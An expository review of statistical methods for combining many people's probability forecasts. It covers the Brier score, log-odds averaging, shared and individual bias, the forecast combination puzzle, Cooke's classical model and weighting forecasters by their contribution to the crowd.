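# Correcting forecasters' systematic biases when combining their forecasts

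## What a forecaster's bias is and what averaging does to it

Governments, companies and forecasting websites often ask many people for the probability of the same event and combine the answers into one forecast. The combined forecast tends to be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But many forecasters regularly give probabilities that are too high or too low, and a whole group can lean the same way, in which case averaging does not cancel the error. Statisticians and psychologists have proposed averaging everyone equally and relying on errors to cancel, giving more weight to people with good records, adjusting each person's forecasts before combining them, or adjusting the average afterwards. Which of these helps depends on the kind of error the forecasters make.

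Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% probability to each of a hundred events, such as a minister resigning, a ceasefire holding or a currency losing a tenth of its value. The questions have since resolved, meaning their outcomes are known, and 45 of the events happened. The forecaster has a calibration problem. A well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 60 of every hundred events given a 60% probability happen. A single question could not have revealed the problem, since an event with a true probability of 60% fails to happen four times in ten. Ten questions would hardly have helped, because four or five events happening instead of the expected six could easily be luck. Over a hundred questions, a shortfall of 15 is about three standard deviations, so luck is a poor explanation.

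The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. For this forecaster, each of the 45 events that happened adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total and each of the 55 that did not adds 0.6² = 0.36, so the average is 0.27. Saying 45% every time would have scored 0.2475. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the gap between the forecast of 60% and the 45% of events that happened. Someone who knew nothing about the questions and answered 50% to all of them would have scored 0.25, which is better than this forecaster's 0.27.

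Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) as a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their real opinion. If you believe the probability is q and state p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2, exactly double the version above, and some later work keeps that scale. Brier also made an early check of calibration, on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability between 60% and 79%, it rained 40% of the time; when they gave 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier advised such forecasters to adjust the scale. This is the idea behind what people now call recalibration, which means changing stated probabilities by a rule fitted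 to past outcomes.

### Log odds and two ways to average

Percentage points are an awkward unit for bias because a forecaster who should say 92%, for example, cannot be fifteen points too high. Statisticians therefore often work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60; 40%, 10% and 1% have the same values with a minus sign. Our forecaster said 60% (0.41) when 45% (−0.20) was right, and so was too high by 0.61. The same error applied to a correct value of 92% gives about 95%.

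The two simplest ways to combine forecasts are the simple average, which is the unweighted mean of the stated probabilities, and the log-odds average, which is the mean of their log odds converted back to a probability. Suppose the right value is 90%, and two forecasters miss it by 2 in log odds, one too high and the other too low, so they say 98.5% and 55%. Their log-odds average is the correct 90%, but their simple average is 77%.

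Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that even purely random error pulls the simple average towards 50%, because the probability scale has ends. If the correct value is 90%, a forecast can be at most ten points too high but up to ninety points too low. Baron and colleagues assume that errors are symmetric in log odds, and defend this assumption as good enough for practical purposes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a formula for combining forecasts on the log-odds scale in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*.

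Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so an analyst has to replace them with less extreme values before averaging log odds, and the choice of values affects the result. Suppose nine people say 50% and one says 100%. The simple average is 55%. The log-odds average is 61% if the analyst replaces the 100% with 99%, but 72% if the replacement is 99.99%. Researchers have made both choices on a closely related scale, and the decision is easy to overlook in a paper's methods section.

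### Optimism, overconfidence, noise and missing information

In forecasting research, an optimist is someone who regularly gives too high a probability to the event asked about, whether that event is good or bad. For example, a person who keeps overrating the chance of war is an optimist about war. A pessimist regularly gives too low a probability. Separately, a forecaster can be overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or underconfident, giving probabilities too close to the middle.

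A single forecast isn't enough to distinguish optimism from overconfidence. An overconfident person and an optimist might both say 90% for events that happen 80% of the time. For events that happen 20% of the time, the overconfident person says 10% and the optimist says 36%. In log odds, the overconfident person has multiplied every correct value by about 1.6, and the optimist has added 0.81 to every one. On a calibration plot, which sets stated probabilities against observed frequencies, optimism moves the whole line down and overconfidence tilts it.

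Bias, meaning persistent optimism or pessimism, also differs from lack of information and from noise, which is error that varies unpredictably from one forecast to the next. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate the three with a coin game in *Bias, Information, Noise*. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone with no information about the tosses should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary, but they are related to the result. A biased forecaster believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and, with no information about the tosses, says 36%. A noisy forecaster has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two, so they also say 0% or 50%, but their forecasts have no connection to the result.

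The expected Brier scores are 0.125 for the person who saw the first toss, 0.19 for the person with no clue, 0.20 for the biased one and 0.25 for the noisy one. Suppose a thousand of each kind play and we take the simple average of each group's forecasts. The noisy forecasters, each misled by a different toss, average about 25%, because averaging removes nearly all their noise. The biased forecasters, who all believe in a 60% coin, average 36%, which is exactly as wrong as each of their individual forecasts.

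A third effect of averaging is that it can fail to combine what different forecasters know. Suppose people are estimating the probability that two fair coin tosses both came up heads, and half of them see the first toss while the other half see the second. If both tosses are heads, everyone says 50%, so the average is 50%, even though the two groups together know for certain that both are heads. Nobody has made a mistake, but the average is not extreme enough. This effect is the basis for Baron and colleagues' second reason for moving averages closer to 0% or 100%.

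Satopää and colleagues depart from the definitions above by using "bias" only for systematic over- or underestimation and counting over- and underconfidence as noise. They reason that adding random error to calibrated forecasts spreads them too widely, which is enough to make them overconfident. So when they report that a method "reduced noise", it may have corrected overconfidence.

### The IARPA tournaments and the wording of questions

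Most of the evidence on these matters comes from forecasting contests that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. In its programme description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, IARPA asked for better ways to draw probabilities out of analysts and to combine them mathematically, using such things as past performance and expertise. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The questions covered pandemics, changes of leader, negotiations and economic shifts; one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012. *Psychological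 Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which had 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The project randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone, in a team whose members could argue with one another, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts on the outcome. In the first year, some of those who worked alone could also see others' forecasts. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters from each year, its "superforecasters", into elite teams. IARPA (2017) announced the public release of the Good Judgment data, and most later studies of combination methods use them.

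Mellers and colleagues found these forecasters well calibrated overall and slightly overconfident. Their worst forecasts were those of 100%. These came true only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. The calibration curves begin at 50%, because the researchers counted a forecast as correct if the outcome the forecaster thought more likely happened. A 20% "yes" counted as an 80% "no". This is a reasonable way to look for overconfidence, but it hides optimism. The optimist described above, who says 90% when the probability is 80% and 36% when it is 20%, would look overconfident on the first set of events and underconfident on the second.

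Measuring optimism requires keeping "yes" and "no" apart, so the result depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether Berlusconi will leave office, a forecaster who says 60% when 45% is right is too optimistic by 0.61 in log odds. If the question is whether he will stay, the same opinion becomes 40% when 55% is right, and the forecaster is too pessimistic by 0.61. In a set of questions with haphazard wording, a strong and consistent lean could average out to zero.

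Satopää and colleagues dealt with this by recoding every yes-or-no question so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. For example, "yes" meant that Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011, and the answer turned out to be "no". Thirty days before the questions resolved, most groups of forecasters put too much probability on change, which had a base rate (the frequency with which such events happen) of only about 19%. The elite teams showed no clear bias in either direction. In these data, then, optimism meant overestimating the chance of change, and people in different experimental conditions shared this bias.

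The recoding does not work for every question. Baron and colleagues point out that for some questions, such as which party will win an election, neither outcome is more naturally the event "happening" than the other. So they chose a correction that moves a forecast towards or away from 50% and has no term for raising or lowering all forecasts.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A little algebra shows how much of each error survives when many people's forecasts go into one average. Write person i's forecast of an event, in log odds, as

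xᵢ = θ + B + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here θ is the right value. B is the shared bias, the persistent error that everyone in the group has in common. The term bᵢ is the individual bias, the part of person i's persistent error that differs from the group's; across people it has mean zero and variance β². The last term, eᵢ, is noise, with mean zero and variance σ², independent from person to person. The log-odds average of n people misses θ by B plus the mean of the bᵢ plus the mean of the eᵢ. Square that and take the expected value. The cross terms vanish, since the errors are independent with mean zero, and the variance of a mean of n independent terms is the variance of one of them divided by n. The expected squared error is therefore

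B² + (β² + σ²)/n

This example uses the illustrative values B = 0.4, β = 0.6 and σ = 0.8. A shared bias of 0.4 turns a correct forecast of 45% into 55%.

| Forecasters | Shared bias | Individual bias | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.17 |

Shared bias is the smallest of the three errors for a single forecaster, but it makes up nearly all the error when a hundred people's forecasts are averaged. Which bias is more useful to correct therefore depends on the number of forecasters. For one person, removing the individual bias perfectly would lower the error from 1.16 to 0.80, while removing the shared bias would lower it only to 1.00. For ten people, removing everyone's individual bias would lower the error from 0.26 to 0.22, while removing the shared bias would lower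 it to 0.10. A forecaster's own record doesn't show how much of their bias is shared. Our forecaster's 0.61 might be 0.4 of shared bias and 0.2 of individual bias, or all individual bias, and we can only tell by looking at other people's forecasts on similar questions.

Averaging the forecasts of a fixed panel does not fully cancel individual biases. If the same ten people answer every question, the mean of their individual biases is the same each time. With β = 0.6, its typical size is 0.6/√10, or about 0.19, and it either adds to the shared bias of 0.4 on every question or subtracts from it on every question. The panel therefore has one persistent bias, and an analyst who looks only at the panel's average cannot tell how much of it is shared and how much is left over from individual biases.

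The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, of which independent noise is probably the least realistic. People who follow the same news make some of the same mistakes on the same day. If the noise of any two forecasters has a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.17, and adding more forecasters barely reduces it. The formula also assumes that a bias stays constant across topics and over time, but Satopää and colleagues found that even superforecasters' bias shifted as a question neared its end.

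The right value θ is an idealisation, because an event either happens or does not. It has to mean something like the best probability anyone could derive from all the information the forecasters hold between them. Lack of information does not fit the sum, because it pulls forecasts towards the middle, upwards on some questions and downwards on others, whereas B always pushes in the same direction.

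Squared error in log odds also differs from the Brier score. An error of 0.4 in log odds adds about 0.01 to the expected Brier score when the correct probability is 50%, but only about 0.0005 when it is 5%. The same bias can therefore matter a good deal on uncertain questions and hardly at all on nearly certain ones.

The tournament data largely fit the formula. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, estimated what averaging did for untrained individuals thirty days before resolution. The simple average lowered their expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, mostly because of the drift towards 50%. Larger crowds, up to 75 people, improved the average only a little, and the drift remained. Averaging on an unbounded scale very similar to log odds avoided most of the drift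 and left the forecasters' bias about the same. These estimates come from a fitted model with a single bias for each group, which counts a person's own persistent lean as noise, so some of the 0.07 reduction probably comes from individual biases cancelling out.

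## The case for averaging everyone equally

Many statisticians and economists think it is usually best to leave biased forecasts uncorrected and take the plain mean. Individual biases largely cancel in a big group, so removing them gains little. Weights or corrections also have to be estimated from past forecasts, usually only a few, and errors in those estimates can do more harm than the correction does good. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, trace a short version of this case to a 1992 article by Palm and Zellner. Palm and Zellner argue that equal weights need no estimating, that averaging often removes much of the individual bias, and that a fair comparison with any other weights has to count the uncertainty in estimating them.

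The same reasoning applies to correcting people's forecasts. Take the illustrative panel of a hundred people from the previous section, whose log-odds average had an expected squared error of 0.17. Suppose an analyst corrects each person by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes of twenty questions, all of them close to 50–50. Chance variation in the outcomes gives each correction a standard error of about 0.45 in log odds. Everyone answered the same questions, so this error shifts all hundred corrections in the same direction and averaging does not remove it. Correction removes the biases but adds an error with an expected square of 0.20, bringing the total to 0.21, compared with 0.17 without correction. Correction starts to reduce the total error at about 25 questions of this kind, or nearly 70 if the events have a probability of about 10%, because rare events provide less information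 about bias. The case for averaging everyone equally is therefore strongest when forecasters' records are short.

### The best weight for two forecasters

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger started the modern study of weights in 1969. They assumed that two forecasters are unbiased and make errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error has variance

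V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that one forecaster is somewhat better and the two make many of the same mistakes. The best weight on the better forecaster is 0.33/0.45, or 0.73, which is far from 0.5 but barely improves the forecast compared with equal weighting.

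| Weight on the better forecaster | How an analyst might arrive at it | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Mistaking the worse forecaster for the better one | 1.066 |
| 0.50 | Equal weights | 0.993 |
| 0.55 | Using the two variances and ignoring the correlation | 0.984 |
| 0.73 | The formula, with the true values | 0.968 |
| 1.00 | Using only the better forecaster | 1.000 |

The best weight lowers the error variance by 2.5% compared with equal weights. Weights from 0.5 to 0.97 do at least as well as equal weights, and all others do worse.

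In practice nobody knows the true values, so the analyst has to estimate the weight from past errors. According to Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025), with m forecasters and T past outcomes, this estimation raises the error variance by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, even under ideal conditions. For two forecasters the increase is 1/T, so a gain of 2.5% over the simple average needs about 40 past outcomes to break even. With 20, the estimated weight typically misses 0.73 by about 0.33, so values from 0.4 to 1.06 would not be unusual. (A weight above 1 gives the other forecaster a negative weight.) The expected error variance is then 1.016, which is worse than using either the simple average or the better forecaster alone. With 100 past outcomes it is 0.978, which is 1.5% lower than the simple average's.

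Unpredictability in the outcome itself doesn't change the best weight, but it makes that weight harder to estimate from the track record. If an unforecastable shock with a variance of 1 is added to the errors in the example, the break-even point rises from 40 outcomes to about 80. This matters for yes-or-no events, whose outcomes always involve a good deal of chance.

A simpler formula loses less. It ignores the correlation and weights each forecaster by the inverse of their error variance. This gives a target weight of 0.55 instead of 0.73, which gives up most of the possible gain. But with 20 past outcomes, the estimated weight typically misses that target by only 0.07, and the expected error variance is 0.986, still slightly lower than with equal weights.

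### The forecast combination puzzle

In theory the best weights can never do worse than equal ones, but in applications simple combinations kept beating elaborate ones. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, though the pattern was known decades earlier. Newbold and Granger reported in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In a forecasting competition on 1,001 economic series in the early 1980s, the simple average beat the other combination that the organisers tried. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, annotated more than 200 works and found that the simple average was best or almost best in many studies. Clemen left open why it works so well and under what conditions other methods work better.

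Most explanations of why equal weighting works start from estimation error. Smith and Wallis, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), reproduced the puzzle in simulations and in a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's data, and attributed it to error in weights estimated from limited samples. Their results also support the old advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors. The textbook derivation treats weights as fixed, but estimated weights vary with the data. Claeskens and colleagues showed in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2014) that once the derivation allows for this, a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. Weights can also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements in which every forecasting model is wrong in some way and the conditions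 it relies on shift, so weights meant to be optimal can do worse than the simple average.

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the possible gains from weighting are small, and Elliott and Liao checked whether they are. They used forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that goes back to 1968. Any two forecasters who had answered in at least 40 of the same quarters made errors of similar size, and their errors were positively correlated, in most cases strongly. Elliott and Liao then generated random groups of forecasters with equal error variances and positive correlations. In the vast majority of groups, perfect weights would have beaten the simple average by less than 5%. For seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, which a quarterly survey takes 25 years to produce, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than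 the accuracy lost by estimating the weights. With 200 outcomes, about 90% still were.

They also worked out that, under these assumptions, averaging does worst when some forecasters are near-copies of one another. In one of their simulations, two of five forecasters made independent errors and the other three gave almost the same forecast. Averaging all five gave an expected squared error of 1.66, against 1.50 for averaging only the independent pair. Searching past data for the best subset to average gave 1.52. So even in the worst case, the remedy was an equal average of fewer forecasters.

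Small gains are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights on the same forecasts must differ by a surprising amount before one is meaningfully more accurate than the other, because variation in the forecasts is much larger than the effect of the weights. Nearly all this work concerns forecasts of quantities such as growth. For probability forecasts, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are exactly right. The main condition is that all forecasters are equally skilled, which the paper treats as a plausible default when nobody can be sure who is better.

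### Tests on economic surveys

Surveys of professional economists are useful for testing ways to combine forecasts, since many people forecast the same few numbers for years. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) used the European Central Bank's survey to test weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, versions of such weights pulled towards a simpler starting point, trimmed means, and combinations built from the forecasts' main common patterns. They tested each scheme on outcomes that were not in the data used to fit it. Few schemes beat the simple average for growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but Genre and colleagues warned that, with so many schemes tested, a few should be expected to do well by luck.

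Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, ran a similar test on US unemployment. They chose six forecasters who had answered in at least 70 of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, and scored the combinations from 2006 onwards. The simple average beat five of the six individuals and was within half a percent of the sixth. Estimated optimal weights had a mean squared error 3% higher than the simple average. Correcting for each forecaster's past errors before averaging was 21% worse. This was a small test, but the six were among the survey's most regular participants, so most others would provide even less data for estimating weights and biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) left weighting out of its analysis of survey data because individual forecasters' records were too short.

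Equal weights lose some of their advantage when data are plentiful. Wang and colleagues describe the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. But the second-best method learned its weights from features of the series across the whole collection. This fits the estimation-error explanation, since no panel of human forecasters has nearly that much past data.

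### American football

In *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005) tested weighting people's probability forecasts by their past performance. They used an online contest in which 1,966 people could enter each team's chance of winning, for 210 National Football League games in the autumn of 2003. The contest scored each forecast as 100 − 400p², where p is the probability given to the losing team, so a 50% forecast always scored zero. An 80% forecast gained 84 points if right and lost 156 if wrong. Each week the researchers weighted people by their accumulated scores, shifted upwards so that nobody had a negative weight. They also tried averaging only the top scorers so far.

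Neither weighting participants nor leaving out those with poorer records helped. The simple average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, and the weighted average did about as well. Adding people with poorer records improved the simple average or left it unchanged, and accuracy levelled off after about 200 people. This held even though many participants had negative totals, meaning that they would have done better by always forecasting 50%. Chen and colleagues suggested that different people's biases offset one another. Averages on a logarithmic scale did slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.225 unweighted and 0.224 weighted, because low-ranked participants often forecast 0% or 100%. None of the differences in average scores was statistically significant.

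The test was an easy one for equal averaging. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they tried only one weighting formula. It weighted people in proportion to their scores, which produces something very close to a plain average when there are a thousand or more people. The records covered at most one season. A football game, like an election, also has no natural "yes" side, so the test could not show how shared optimism affects an average.

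### The median and trimming

A simple average gives everyone equal influence, including people who mistype or who always say 99%. Several easily computed variants limit the resulting error without needing anyone's track record. If five people say 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the simple average is 29%, while the median, the middle forecast, is 15%. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 16%. A winsorized mean replaces the highest and lowest with their nearest neighbours, 20% and 12%, and also gives 16%.

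The median has an extra advantage for probabilities. With an odd number of forecasters, it is the same whether calculated from probabilities or log odds. A forecast of 100% also pulls it no further than one of 95% would, so the analyst need not decide what to substitute for certainty. But the median is noisier than the mean. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of 100 forecasts is about as noisy as the mean of 64. And if the person who said 90% knew something the others did not, all three variants discard most of that information.

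Wang and colleagues find no agreement on whether the mean or the median is more accurate, with some studies favouring each and one showing no significant difference. Trimmed and winsorized means look most useful when forecasters disagree widely. When people forecast probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as different inflation rates, trimming can also change the spread of the combined forecast. Dropping the people with the highest and lowest central estimates narrows it, which helps if the average is underconfident, while dropping those in the middle widens it, which helps if the average is overconfident.

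### Shared bias

Supporters of equal averaging have to concede that shared bias remains, even in an example from Bates and Granger's own article, which Liu and Vasnev reprint. Two statistical methods forecast monthly airline passenger miles for 1953. Their mean squared errors were 196 and 188, and averaging them equally reduced the error to 150. Opposite errors partly cancelled in July, but in November both methods were 12 too high, and the average was too high in every month from May to December. Liu and Vasnev adjusted each month's average by half the previous month's error, and the mean squared error fell from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had made over the better method.

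Like the simple average, the median and the trimmed mean don't remove a bias that all forecasters share, because raising every forecast by the same amount raises both by that amount. Weighting has the same problem. If every forecaster is too high by 0.4 in log odds, any weighted average of their log odds is also too high by 0.4, as long as the weights add up to one.

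## The case for weighting forecasters by track record

Equal averaging is hard to beat when forecasters are about equally good, or when nobody can tell which of them are better. Supporters of weighting think that neither condition holds for many panels. They argue that some forecasters are much more accurate than others, stay more accurate from year to year, and can be identified from a modest number of resolved questions. If so, equal averaging wastes some of what the better forecasters know. The main weighting schemes differ in what they count as a good record and in how steeply the weights rise with it.

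### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model" with colleagues in the 1980s for panels of engineers and scientists. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to a panel of AI language models.

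For each quantity they forecast, the experts state three values, which they think the true figure has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. They also answer test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. In a US study of food-borne illness, for example, one test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas for turning the experts' answers to the test questions into weights.

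The analyst starts with a calibration score. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true figures fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pⱼ, and let sⱼ be the actual shares over N test questions. The mismatch is

D = 2N Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst gets it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With ten test questions, four imaginary experts would score as follows.

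| Expert | True figures in each interval, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly ideal | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| Optimistic | 2, 7, 1, 0 | 0.03 |

Two more true figures outside the expert's 5%-to-95% range cut the score from 0.83 to 0.10, and another two cut it to 0.002.

The next score, for information, is higher the narrower an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all the values the panel considered plausible. It does not depend on the true figures. It also varies much less than the calibration score, so it mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

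An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted average of the experts' distributions the best score on the test questions. In theory, some cut-off is needed for experts to maximise their long-run expected score by stating what they really believe. Choosing the best cut-off often gives zero weight even to experts with good scores, on the reasoning that the few who remain already cover what those experts know.

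The optimist in the last row of the table loses nearly all influence, but the analyst does not correct the optimist's answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" because "calibration" makes engineers think that someone is adjusting the experts like instruments. If an expert's estimates are always a fifth too high but otherwise excellent, this method discards knowledge that a simple correction would save.

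Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, criticises Brier-type scores with an example in which two people each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first person, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second person is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke thinks a score that ranks them this way is unsuitable for choosing experts. But the second person knows exactly which days will be wet and is only underconfident. Anyone willing to recalibrate the forecasts would much prefer the second person's, yet weights driven by calibration would give that person almost no influence.

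### The dispute over testing it

The weighted combination scored higher than the equal-weight one in 44 of the first 45 panels that used the method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this is weak evidence because the researchers scored both combinations with the same test questions and formula that had set the weights.

Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. The answers to a panel's actual questions seldom become known, so Clemen left out one test question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and forecast the missing answer. Weighting beat equal averaging in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for weighting among 28 panels but not among 40.

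Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to weighting. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with a coin. One person says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their average forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining record has one more head than tails, which makes the first person's view four times as likely as the second's. The first person then gets a weight of 4/5, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%, but the missing toss was tails. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error. So for every toss, the test gives more weight to the person whose forecast was further from the result.

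The argument for weighting forecasters by track record is sound, but it depends on how much a single question can change the weights. In a study of how pollution spreads in the atmosphere, with eight experts and 23 test questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.59, depending on which question was dropped.

Cooke proposed setting forecasters' weights on one half of the test questions and scoring them on the other half. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke settled on 80% of the questions for setting the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

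| Test | Questions that set the weights | Weighting beat equal averaging in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 tests on 13 panels |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 panels |

Although the 33 panels are among the 49, luck is a poor explanation for the last result. The weighted combinations do better mostly because their ranges are narrower. On new questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights (a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5), but their ranges were so much narrower that the product of their calibration and narrowness scores was higher. A user who mainly fears surprises might still choose equal weights.

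For single best estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the simple average of the experts' middle values typically had errors 65% larger than the weighted combination and 46% larger than an equal-weight combination of the experts' full distributions. Errors from the equal-weight combination were therefore only about 13% larger than those from the weighted one. The rest of the improvement over the simple average comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the distributions.

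Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, a thousand times per panel, which keeps the same set of answers but removes any lasting difference in skill. If the experts did not differ in skill, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck might explain all the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

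Experts do differ, but ten test questions rank them only roughly. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Larger differences are easier to detect. Cooke calculated that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time will outscore a perfectly calibrated expert in 14% of comparisons based on ten questions, and in 24% of those based on five.

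The cut-off makes the instability worse. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, leaving out three questions in each of the 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were left out. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions. With the best-scoring cut-off, nearly all the weight fell on one or two experts, and the combination was little or no better than equal averaging on new questions. Without a cut-off, the combination's error score was 13% to 19% lower than that of equal averaging. Some practitioners had already reached this conclusion and set the cut-off low enough for every expert to count.

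### Weighting by contribution to the crowd

Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, judge each person by what they add to the group. They compute the Brier score of the group's simple average over the resolved questions, remove one person, and compute it again. The person's contribution is

Cᵢ = average over questions of [(average without i − outcome)² − (average with i − outcome)²]

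A forecaster's contribution is positive if the group does better with that person than without. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose nine people give an event a 20% chance, a tenth says 70%, and the event happens. The tenth person raises the average to 25%, which lowers the group's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.5625, a contribution of 0.0775. If the nine had said 90% and the tenth 95%, the contribution would have been about 0.001. Credit therefore goes mainly to people who moved the average toward the outcome when the crowd was badly wrong. If the crowd's average is usually too high, those people will include some who simply forecast lower than everyone else, so weighting by contribution can offset some of the crowd's bias.

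Budescu and Chen tested the method on a public website where volunteers chose which current events to forecast. By January 2012, 1,233 people had forecast 104 yes-or-no events, and 420 of them had answered at least ten questions. For each event, the researchers computed the weights from all the others. This is the procedure that Cooke considers unfair to weighting, though it also lets the weights draw on events that came later. On Brier's scale, the results were:

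| Combination | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Simple average of the 420 | 0.163 |
| Simple average of those with positive contributions (about 220) | 0.135 |
| Weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| Weighted by each person's own past score | 0.227 |

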